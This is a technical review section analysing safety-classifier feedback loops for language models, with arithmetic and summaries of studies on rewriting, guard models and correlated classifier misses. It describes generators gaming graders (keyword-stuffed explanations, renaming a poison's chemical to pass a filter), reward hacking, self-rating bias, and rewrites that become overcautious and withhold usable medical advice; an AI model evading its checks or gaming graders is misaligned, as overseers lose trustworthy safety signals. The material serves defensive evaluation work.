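If a prompt produces harmful drafts 95% of the time, a redraw is also 95% likely to be harmful. Rewriting with feedback gives the generator the rejected draft and the classifier's reasons, which can make the next draft much safer. It can also make the classifier worse at judging that draft, because the generator now has information about what the classifier flags.

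### What feedback does to the arithmetic

Let p′ be the harmful share among rewrites and m′ the classifier's miss rate on them. After a rejection, a rewrite results in harmful text with probability p′m′, compared with pm for a redraw. The rewrite is therefore the less risky choice only if

p′m′ < pm

A rewrite is riskier than a redraw if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the harmful share falls. For the hard prompt, with p = 95%, m = 5% and f = 2%, if feedback cuts the harmful share to 30%, a rewrite becomes riskier once the classifier misses more than 15.8% of harmful rewrites.

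The table shows a loop with two attempts and a refusal as the fallback. Only the second attempt differs between rows.

| Second attempt | Chance that it passes | Harmful text delivered | Harmless text delivered | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw | 9.7% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 81.6% |
| Rewrite that removes harm (p′ = 30%, m′ = 5%) | 70.1% | 6.1% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Rewrite that removes some harm and disguises some (p′ = 30%, m′ = 50%) | 83.6% | 18.3% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
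| Rewrite that only disguises harm (p′ = 95%, m′ = 50%) | 52.4% | 47.7% | 9.3% | 43.0% |

An operator who watches only the classifier's verdicts sees just the first column of figures. All three kinds of rewrite appear very successful there, and the safest doesn't have the highest pass rate. To find out which kind is safest, someone has to check the delivered texts with a method the loop doesn't use.

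Rewriting with feedback can raise the classifier's miss rate even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. Suppose the classifier rejects instructions for making a poison mainly because they name the chemical, and the feedback cites a policy on dangerous substances. The model might respond with a small edit that replaces the name with a nickname. The new version may pass the classifier, though the instructions still work.

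Feedback after a false alarm causes a different problem, because it leads the generator to remove something harmless. Suppose the classifier wrongly rejects a love story about a gay couple for "sexual content". A redraw may well feature another gay couple, but a rewrite based on that feedback is more likely to remove the gay couple.

Each rewrite also starts from the previous version, so the attempts are not independent and the formula (1 − a)^K no longer gives the chance of a refusal. A loop may fix the problem on the first rewrite or make the same inadequate edit every time.

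### Two rewriting loops, step by step

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, describe a loop that tells the rewriter which policies a draft seems to break. It works like this:

1. An assessor, built on a small language model, converts the user's question and the draft into a vector of length 1 in a 256-dimensional space. Each policy has its own set of eight directions in that space. The policy's score is the squared length of the part of the vector that lies along those directions, so it runs from 0 to 1.
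2. The assessor labels the draft safe or unsafe from a seven-number summary of the scores, which includes the highest, the second highest and the average. This step doesn't use the text itself. If the label is "safe", the system delivers the draft.
3. If the label is "unsafe", the system picks the policies with the highest scores and looks up their descriptions in ordinary language.
4. A separate rewriter model receives the question, the draft and those descriptions, and writes a new version.
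5. The same assessor checks the new version. If it is still unsafe, the system repeats steps 3 to 5 with the policies that now score highest.
6. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, the user gets a refusal.

The rewriter always picks the most likely next word, so its attempts differ only because each starts from a new draft and may be given different policies.

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop for patients' medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes the answer, and two copies of a small Llama model each rate its risk from 1 to 5. One rates clinical danger, such as recommending a drug without knowing the patient's history, and the other rates hallucination, which means false or unsupported claims. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the evaluators' feedback to GPT-4o-mini, up to three times. If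 the answer still fails, the system refuses and advises the patient to see a professional. The process averages about 13.8 seconds per query.

One of their examples shows how such a loop can make an answer less useful. A parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101. The researchers planted a draft that listed doses of two common medicines, and it scored 4 on both scales. The rewrite, which scored 2 and 1, says over-the-counter medicines may help, but the right use depends on age and weight, and the parent should consult a professional. That is safer than listing doses for a child of unknown weight, but the parent still doesn't know what to give.

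### Who graded the rewrites

In PolicyMem, the assessor accepted 99.1% of the flagged responses after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three, while 0.1% ended in a refusal. These figures come from the same assessor that ran the loop.

The rewriter had also been trained on the assessor's judgments. During training, it produced several versions of each flagged response and learned to imitate the one that the assessor rated safest. In a second stage, it learned to prefer accepted versions over rejected ones. A high acceptance rate was therefore likely even if the rewriter had only learned to pass the assessor's check, rather than to make responses harmless.

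Bei and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 grade rewrites from 1 to 4. Neither model was used in the loop or in training the rewriter. The last column shows how often a rewrite scored at least 3 on every applicable measure.

| Rewriter | Safety | Legitimate information kept | Helpfulness | Good on every measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B without extra training | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
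| Qwen3-8B without extra training | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with GPT-4o as teacher | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B trained on the assessor's choices | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

This is good evidence that the rewriter removed harm instead of disguising it. The safety grades averaged 3.98 out of 4, so at most about 1% of them can have been 2 or lower. Nearly all of the 23% of rewrites that fell short must therefore have lost legitimate information or been of little use to the user. The assessor doesn't check for either problem, so the loop would deliver those rewrites.

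The outside models graded only single rewrites, so their grades provide no evidence about texts that took two or three rounds. Fewer than 1% of the flagged responses needed a second round, but the rewriter had received the most feedback on those. The graders are also language models and could overlook the same harmful texts as the assessor.

The evidence for CareGuardAI's loop is much weaker. On three sets of test questions, 98.7%, 99.8% and 99.5% of its answers met both thresholds, compared with 84.5%, 86.7% and 60% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But the two evaluators that ran the loop also produced these scores, and at least one of them is fairly inaccurate. In a separate test, the hallucination score had an AUROC of 77%, meaning it would rank a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random true one about 77% of the time.

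The loop also refined at most about 1% of the answers in each set, so refinement can't explain gains of 13 to 40 percentage points. Most of the improvement must have come from the instructions that the system gives GPT-4o-mini before it writes anything.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. In the first set, the system blocked about six answers but refined only about one, although it is described as refining an answer up to three times before refusing. The paper's examples suggest it may block the most dangerous answers straight away. In another test, Nasarian and colleagues removed the clinical check and kept the hallucination check. The share of answers refined rose from 0.5% to 60.5%, although removing one of the two checks should make refinement rarer.

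### Feedback compared with a fresh attempt

To find out whether the feedback itself helps, an experiment has to compare rewriting with retrying on the same failed drafts. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, did this with their own company's product. Its evaluator scores answers from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, fairness and reliability. Of 4,276 answers from four commercial models, 426 had an overall score below the threshold of 7. Each of these went through three methods, with up to three attempts per method:

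| Method | Reached the threshold | Average final score | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retries by the original model | 49.1% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Rewriting with feedback by the original model | 60.3% | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Rewriting with feedback by a safety-tuned model | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |

The paper's main comparison is 96.9% against 49.1%, but those two methods differ in the model as well as the feedback. When the model stayed the same, feedback raised the share of answers that reached the threshold by only 11 points and left the average score unchanged. Either the rewrites that passed did so by a smaller margin, or the ones that failed scored lower. Of the 169 answers that were still below the threshold after the original model rewrote them with feedback, 21 ended up worse than they started.

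Nearly all of the safety-tuned model's answers passed the evaluator, but they were less useful. The original answers had averaged 4.70 for usefulness. GPT-5.2 graded usefulness outside the loop, although it had also written some of the answers. The evaluator that supplied the feedback also decided which answers reached the threshold, and nobody outside the loop graded whether the rewrites were safe or responsible.

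The experiment is also better evidence about general quality than about harm. Only 0.9% of the 4,276 answers failed on safety, while 93% failed on transparency, which includes disclosing reasoning and citing sources.

The same team tried feedback on AI agents, which can take actions such as changing files or sending money. With no checks, 10.6% of runs included an unsafe action. Checking each action beforehand and blocking dangerous ones lowered this to 7.7%. When the agent was also sent the objection so that it could revise its plan, the rate was 7.1%, a further drop too small to distinguish from chance. In the 31 cases where an agent revised its plan, it never switched to a different unsafe action.

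A clearer result comes from computer code, where a program can check the outcome. *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) tested whether code written by language models can be safely rerun after a crash. A refund program, for example, might credit the customer and then crash before marking the order as refunded. Running it again would give the customer a second refund. The test program crashed each piece of code just before its database, file and email operations, ran it again and inspected the result.

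They gave 265 unsafe programs to ten models to repair, and also had the models write programs from scratch with an explicit request for crash safety. Repairing worked better for nearly every model:

| Models | Safe after one repair | Safe when written from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Six smaller models run locally | 4% to 50% | 1% to 38% |
| Four models used through an online service | 87% to 97% | 59% to 81% |

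Adding detail to the feedback made little difference. Each model tried to repair every program under three kinds of feedback, the plainest of which stated only the requirement and that the program had failed it. Adding the crash that caused the failure raised the success rate by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and adding a diagnosis from a simple code checker raised it by 4.9 points. If the same is true of harmful text, an operator could name the policy that a draft broke without revealing the draft's score or the phrases that triggered the classifier. That would keep most of the benefit while giving the generator less information it could use to evade the classifier.

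Rewriting is riskier with a weak model. Between 13% and 34% of the smaller models' repairs introduced a kind of failure that the original program didn't have, compared with 0% to 7% for the other four models.

### Convergence on the grader

With enough feedback, a generator may produce whatever the grader accepts, which isn't necessarily what the operator wants. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes how this can happen in systems that improve their own prompts. One model proposes a change to a prompt, and another, called the Teacher, accepts or rejects it. The first model can revise a rejected proposal, up to three attempts in all. It keeps the whole conversation, so by the third attempt it has all of the Teacher's earlier objections. Wahi warns that a change accepted at that point may be better or "may simply be better targeted at the Teacher".

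The Teacher's approval was unreliable. Automatic checks in these systems stopped or reversed 13 changes over about fifty rounds of improvement. The Teacher had approved six of these even though they made the system perform worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These cases don't show that the retries made the Teacher less reliable, because it can also approve a harmful change after a single attempt.

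Another incident shows convergence more directly. A system had to explain the faults it found in contracts, and a language model judged its explanations by comparing them with those of human reviewers. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the model that rewrote the system's prompts began to have every explanation open with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding faults. The effect is probably smaller in a loop that rewrites one answer three times, because it has far less opportunity to adapt than this prompt search, which had many cases to learn from.

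Wahi cites two 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues that had already found this behaviour in simpler settings. One shows that feedback loops can lead a language model to exploit its evaluator, and the other shows that this can arise spontaneously when a model repeatedly refines its own text. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving the intended goal.

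Training can also reward the wrong behavior in the guard models themselves. Huang and colleagues trained a guard to label requests as harmful or harmless and explain why. They first rewarded it for using the same keywords as a reference answer, but the guard could label a request harmful, explain why it was harmless and still score well. They switched to a judge that also checks whether the label and the explanation agree.

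More recent work optimises directly against a classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, leave the user's words alone and adjust the numbers that represent those words inside the model. Let X be these numbers and Φ(X) the harm score that OpenAI's moderation classifier gives to the resulting reply. The method makes N small random changes U₁ to U_N, scaled by μ, and generates and scores a reply for each. It then estimates which direction raises the score:

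g = (1/N) × the sum over i of [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

Moving X a short way in the opposite direction should lower the score. The method repeats this up to ten times and stops early if the score falls below 0.1. On five models, it eliminated nearly all flagged replies, usually within two steps. It left already harmless replies to a set of oddly worded but innocent prompts largely unchanged.

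The moderation classifier both guides the search and counts the flagged replies, so the count can be low either because fewer replies are harmful or because the classifier misses more of the harmful ones. In the arithmetic above, the share of replies that are harmful and flagged is p′(1 − m′), which falls when p′ falls or m′ rises.

Wahi's main remedy is to keep some checks outside the models' control. Fixed rules take precedence over the Teacher, and the model that proposes changes never sees a reserved set of test cases. A rewriting loop could work the same way, with a second classifier that checks the final text but never supplies feedback. If that classifier rejects the text, the system should refuse, because another rewrite would let the generator adapt to the second classifier too. Convergence is another reason to keep the attempt limit low.

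### Code repair with hidden tests

In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) made this separation by dividing the tests for each programming task into a visible set and a hidden set. If a program failed a visible test, the model received the failure and rewrote the program, up to twice. The hidden tests ran only once, after the loop had finished. Both sets checked whether the program worked and whether it resisted attack, but the hidden tests used different kinds of input.

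The experiment started with 465 programs, of which 252 failed a visible test and triggered the loop. Feedback turned 80 of those from failing the hidden tests to passing them all, and no program that had passed the hidden tests failed them after the rewrite. This improvement was real, because the model couldn't have adapted to the hidden tests.

The hidden tests also show how reliable the visible ones were. The third row of this table is the difference between the first two:

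| | Passed the visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
| All programs after up to two rewrites | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |
| Programs that passed only after a rewrite | 147 | 38 | 26% |

A program that passed after a rewrite was more than four times as likely to have a hidden flaw as one that passed on the first try. Rewriting with feedback may have fitted programs to the visible tests. But harder tasks are also more likely to need a rewrite, which would produce the same effect even if programs were redrawn without feedback. The experiment didn't test redrawing without feedback, so it can't separate the two explanations.

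The 12 flawed first drafts never triggered the loop because they passed every visible test. In one part of the experiment, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the visible tests in all 55 runs, but five of those programs failed a hidden test. A higher attempt limit would have made no difference, since no visible test failed.

In eight cases, a rewrite broke a program that had worked before. All eight programs had been insecure, so none had counted as a success. The rewritten programs resemble a medical answer that becomes safe by no longer answering the question.

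Liang and colleagues also compared two kinds of feedback on the same 465 first drafts. One was a short list of failures with security problems first, and the other was the full, unsorted error log. The short list led to 80 repairs and no losses, and the full log to 83 repairs and three losses. Each did better on six programs, and they tied on the other 453. As in the crash tests, telling the model that its program had failed mattered more than how the feedback presented the failure.

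### Advice before the first draft

Feedback can also come before the generator writes anything. Huang and colleagues propose a system in which a guard model attaches a warning to any request that seems harmful. The guard also adds notes to some harmless requests, for example to explain that odd spelling is only noise, and leaves other harmless requests unchanged. The guard uses less than 5% as much computation as the generator and adds 2% to 10% to the total time.

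Advice of this kind lowers p for the first draft, which a rewriting loop leaves unchanged. Suppose that a warning cuts the harmful share on the hard prompt from 95% to 30%, as the feedback did in the earlier example, and that a gatekeeper classifier with the usual error rates then checks a single draft:

| Method | Harmful text delivered | Harmless text delivered |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, then one rewrite that removes harm | 6.1% | 66.9% |
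| Warning, one draft | 1.5% | 68.6% |
| Warning on 86% of such prompts, one draft | 2.0% | 59.7% |

The rewriting loop does worse because its first draft is written without a warning and already has a 4.75% chance of being harmful and missed by the classifier. The third row is for a guard that makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues' guard correctly labelled 86% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones. A false alarm does less damage here than in a system that refuses, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a more cautious one.

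Their design doesn't check the answer itself, so it can't stop a harmful draft if the guard misses the request or the generator doesn't follow the warning. An operator can combine the two methods by advising the generator before it writes and checking the draft afterwards.

Before GPT-4o-mini answers, CareGuardAI uses a small model to sort the question into a risk category and look for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. It can also ask the patient multiple-choice questions to fill in missing details. It then attaches instructions such as "do not prescribe". On 466 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, the share of answers with a safety violation fell from 19.7% to 2.8%. Among prescription requests, it fell from 57.7% to 11.3%.

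In their experiment, Liang and colleagues tested a coding version of advance advice by showing the model all the visible tests before it wrote the program. This raised the share of programs that passed every hidden test by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of model and task set, although it lowered the share in two of them. Without any rewriting, the number of programs that passed both sets of tests rose from 201 to 316, and the number that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one rose from 12 to 73. Showing a generator the exact criteria can therefore, like feedback, produce both more good drafts and more bad drafts that pass the check. A general warning about the request reveals less about how the classifier judges the answer.

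Advice can also make answers less informative. In one of CareGuardAI's examples, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. Without instructions, GPT-4o-mini told her to consult her healthcare provider. It added that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication, but that regular or high doses are usually inadvisable. Nasarian and colleagues class this answer as a high-risk prescription. With instructions, the model said only that aspirin is sometimes used in specific circumstances but can pose risks to her and the baby, and that she should ask her doctor or midwife. The researchers acknowledge that the system may be too cautious with low-risk questions.

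## Harmful text that both classifier and generator fail to recognise

Redrawing and rewriting help only if the classifier recognises the generator's harmful drafts. Developers have already trained the generator to refuse requests it recognises as harmful, so the harmful drafts that remain are often less obvious. A classifier trained on examples similar to the generator's may well miss them too.

### What an average miss rate leaves out

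Studies of classifiers usually report recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, which is 1 − m. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful texts, some blatant and some subtle:

| | Texts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Subtle | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

If the generator refuses to write anything blatant, all its harmful drafts are subtle, and the classifier misses half of them. The miss rate m is therefore 50% for this generator, not 5%. On the hard prompt from the earlier examples, where 95% of drafts are harmful, a loop with five attempts would deliver harmful text 88% of the time instead of 19.6%.

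Real benchmarks could fail to reveal a gap like this. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 moderation systems, and the best caught 93% to 96% of harmful content. For the tests on answers, an uncensored model wrote the texts and another model paraphrased them to hide the first one's style. The paraphrasing also removed hedges, and this tended to preserve or amplify the harm. This is a fair way to compare classifiers, but a safety-trained generator's harmful drafts may look quite different from these texts.

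### Requests that the model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the gap for classifiers that check the user's request, not the generator's output. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about gatekeeper classifiers.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model reword them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two people checked the versions of 100 requests. One found that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% of cases, and the other found this in 100%. They could usually pick out the indirect version but often disagreed with the intended order of the other two.

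Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, received every version of each request eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of those 344, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request.

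Karne then set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real chatbot conversations. The recall figures here are for the indirect versions:

| Classifier | Recall on requests that Gemma refused | Recall on requests that Gemma answered | Ratio | Newly answered requests it passed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
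| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

The first four classifiers read the text of the request. The other three use Gemma's internal activity while it processes the request, and they have higher ratios than every text classifier except Llama Guard 3.

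Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the direct requests but only 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Among the classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard's mistakes overlapped least with Gemma's on indirect requests, but its overlap ratio on direct requests was 2.0.

The refused and answered requests in each comparison are different, so Gemma might be answering the milder ones. To check this, Karne sorted the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four text classifiers pooled, recall in every category was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. That makes severity a less likely explanation, although requests within a category can still differ in severity. The pattern was similar with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in place of Gemma. Qwen newly answered 470 requests in softer wording, and the text classifiers passed between 195 and 422 of them.

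### Explicit wording as a sign of harm

Karne's explanation is that the generator and the classifiers all treat explicit wording as evidence of harm. When the same request is worded less explicitly, Gemma is more likely to answer and the classifiers are less likely to flag harm.

To test this, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's internal activity as it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered, without changing their text. Karne added the average difference in activity between the blunt and indirect versions of other requests. At full strength, this raised the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. An alteration calculated entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so bluntness alone was enough to change most verdicts. Karne tested only one classifier and describes the result as consistent with the explanation,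 not proof of it.

Classifiers that use the generator's internal activity are especially likely to share its mistakes. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 of them on 15 models. Using the activity just before the reply, a classifier could catch 44% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false alarm rate. But the improvement tracked each model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the researchers' keyword search had missed. Activity at the end of the user's request was largely independent of that decision, but classifiers that used it did no better than simple ones trained on the text alone.

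### Classifiers that read the answer

An answer can be explicitly harmful even when the request isn't, so an output classifier has evidence that a request classifier lacks, but it may not use it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an output classifier that mostly judged the request after its first round of training.

The classifier was tested on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. The classifier correctly flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the harmless answer alone. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

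This is because about 98% of the harmful answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could score well by learning which prompts lead to harmful answers. Such a classifier would probably miss harmful answers to softly worded requests, just as the request classifiers missed the requests themselves. Regenerating the answer after a false alarm would also achieve little, as with a classifier that checks only the prompt.

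Lenin and colleagues retrained the classifier on 106,043 answers, pairing harmful answers with harmless ones to the same prompt. They then averaged the retrained model with the original. These are the miss rates on six public test sets:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest-Response | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| HarmBench | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 23.9% | 7.9% |
| BeaverTails | 32.5% | 19.4% |
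| SafeRLHF | 31.2% | 21.1% |
| WildGuardTest | 28.7% | 30.1% |
| All texts together | 30.2% | 19.5% |

The false alarm rate also fell, from 23.0% to 14.3%. But the developers had used the classifier's errors on the same test sets to design the new training data, so the improvement on unfamiliar text may be smaller. They also reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version and attributed about a fifth of them to wrong labels in the test sets rather than to the classifier.

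Even after retraining, the miss rate ranges from 6.4% to 30.1%, so the 19.5% average is a poor guide to any particular use. WildGuardTest includes many prompts designed to trick a model. The same company's request classifier does very well on those prompts, but harmful replies are much harder to spot.

There seems to be no equivalent of Karne's study for output classifiers, but an operator can run one on its own system. The operator would collect drafts with the classifier switched off, have people label the harmful ones, and then count how many of those the classifier accepts. About 100 harmful drafts are plenty to tell a miss rate of 50% from one of 5%. If 1% of drafts are harmful, people would have to read about 10,000 drafts to find 100 harmful ones.

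### Why a second classifier adds less than expected

If two classifiers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the probability that both miss the same harmful text is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula to explain when extra safeguards pay off. If ρ is zero, only the first term remains, and two classifiers that each miss 5% together miss 0.25%.

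Now suppose that both classifiers have the results in the example above, catching every blatant text and missing half of the subtle ones at random. Then 25 of the 1,000 texts, or 2.5%, get past both classifiers, which is ten times the rate found by multiplying their average miss rates. Their mistakes on subtle texts are independent, but their misses across all the texts have a correlation of 0.47 because the same texts are hard for both. If the generator's harmful drafts are all subtle, the pair misses 25% of them.

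Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson, who measured how the assumption of independent failures breaks down when programmers write several versions of the same program. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against deliberate attacks and found signs that the same kinds of harmful content are difficult for several of them. Among pairs of safeguards without the guard model, 71% of the association between failures disappeared once they allowed for how easily the unprotected model produced each kind of harmful content.

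Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers, flagging a request if either classifier did. With the original thresholds, the best pair passed 108 of the 344 newly answered requests, compared with 153 for the best single classifier. But the pair's false alarm rate was 1.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone passed 116 at that rate. With more lenient thresholds to keep false alarms at 1%, the best pair passed 163 requests, and all seven classifiers together passed 184. Averaging two classifiers' scores beat the best single classifier for only one pair, which passed 133.

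Correlated misses explain only part of this disappointing result. If the best pair's misses on the 344 requests had been independent, it would still have passed 149, only slightly fewer than the 153 that one classifier passed, because the lenient thresholds cancelled most of the benefit of adding a second. The classifiers' shared weakness shows up mainly in how many of these requests each one misses on its own.

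A 1% limit on false alarms also makes more sense for a filter that only blocks text than for a loop, which can replace a rejected draft. When Karne allowed WildGuard a 10% false alarm rate, the number of requests it missed fell from 177 to 39. Karne emphasises that recall was still higher on refused requests than on answered ones, but the fall in misses matters more to an operator. If output classifiers behave similarly, then for prompts with many acceptable answers, a stricter threshold may help more than a second classifier. The benefit depends on the classifier, though, as Llama Guard 3 still missed 272 requests at 10%.

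### When the generator checks its own drafts

The classifier and generator should miss the same harmful text most often when one model does both jobs, although harm may be clearer in the finished text than it was in the request.

In an early test, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (*LLM Self Defense*, 2023) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 check 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. Both caught 96% to 100% of the harmful ones. However, the researchers had hand-picked Llama 2's harmful answers for being explicitly harmful, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models catch subtle harm. The samples were also small, and one miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 11%.

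How well a model recognises faults in its own output depends on how the developer sets up the check. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of the same code or action in a new conversation and in the conversation where the model had produced it. In one test, models rated their own fixes for software bugs. Working fixes outscored faulty ones about 99% of the time when the model rated them in a new conversation. This fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The ratings rose mainly for faulty fixes, which the check needs to catch.

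In another setting, keeping the check in the same conversation made a model five times as likely to approve code influenced by malicious instructions hidden in the files. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when a model rated another model's work. A developer who tests a self-check on a standard set of texts could therefore miss the problem.

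Running the check in a new conversation largely avoids this bias and requires little more than some repeated computation. But it can't remove weaknesses the model acquired in training, such as treating soft wording as a sign that a request is harmless.

### Retraining the classifier on varied wordings

Karne also tried to correct the classifiers' reliance on explicit wording by retraining Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests. The test used the other 197, 105 of which Gemma had answered indirectly. The threshold again allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary requests.

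| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False alarms on indirectly worded harmless requests | False alarms on harmless requests with alarming words | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
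| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

The paper's abstract gives the improved recall as 89%, while its introduction gives 98%. Both figures are correct, but for different versions of the classifier. The version with 98% recall was trained on indirect wording only in harmful requests, so it learned to associate that wording with harm and flagged 16.1% of indirectly worded harmless requests. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data nearly eliminated these false positives and lowered recall to 89%, which is the fairer measure of the method's performance.

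Alarming words in harmless requests also caused false alarms, for example in a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Karne added requests of this kind, along with a penalty for changing the original classifier's verdicts on harmless text. This halved those false alarms to 4.8% and left recall on the indirect requests at 88%.

Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from a public dataset to the training data. When the harmful training requests kept their original wording, recall on the indirect requests fell to 4%. The added requests were mostly indirect, so the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as safe. The training data has to include both harmful and harmless examples of each style of wording, or the classifier can judge requests by their style instead of their content.

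Lenin and colleagues had the same difficulty with answers. They relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones, which halved the false alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points. In another attempt, the harmful and harmless answers in each pair came from different generators. Accuracy on the test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but results on the public test sets barely changed. The developers suspect that the classifier had partly learned to tell the generators apart.

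Some of Karne's improvement could have a similar cause, because the same language model reworded both the training and the test requests. The rise from 44% to 55% on the 24 other test sets better indicates how the method performs on unfamiliar text. The method also raised Llama Guard 3's recall from 5% to about 90%, but the false alarm rate on harmless requests containing alarming words reached 30%, or 13% with the extra data and penalty.

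### Training the generator to avoid borderline drafts

An operator can also change the generator to suit the classifier. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a generator simply to avoid rejection encourages drafts that score just below the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards drafts for scoring far from the threshold in either direction:

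R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a usefulness score from another model, t is the classifier's estimated probability that the draft is harmful, and 0.5 is the threshold. The second term adds only 0.05 for a borderline draft with t = 0.45. It adds 0.48 for a draft with t = 0.02, and also for one with t = 0.98, because a clearly harmful draft is easy to reject.

Ball and Haupt prove that, under three conditions, the system's value is lowest for drafts that score at the threshold and never decreases as the score moves away from it. As the score rises, the value of delivering the draft must not rise and the value of refusing must not fall, and the two values must be equal at the threshold.

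They trained four models on 7,880 prompts, with an earlier version of Llama Guard as a block-once filter. GPT-4.1 then graded what the user would receive, from 0 to 3 for harm and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The table also includes models trained on the usefulness score alone:

| Generator | Harm before | Harm after training on usefulness alone | Harm after Boundary Guidance | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after Boundary Guidance |
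|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harm in all four models with little change in average helpfulness. But for the three Qwen models, training on usefulness alone worked about as well, so the benefit of avoiding the boundary is clear only for Gemma. Training on the boundary term alone also reduced harm, although the smallest model did this by refusing almost everything. The experiments don't include a generator trained only to avoid rejection, so they can't show that Boundary Guidance improves on that approach.

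The main risk is that the boundary term depends entirely on the classifier's score. A harmful draft that the classifier confidently mistakes for a harmless one, with t = 0.02, receives the full 0.48. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could make such drafts more common, raising the miss rate while the scores appear to improve. GPT-4.1's grades suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale here, although GPT-4.1 may miss some of the same harmful text as the classifier.

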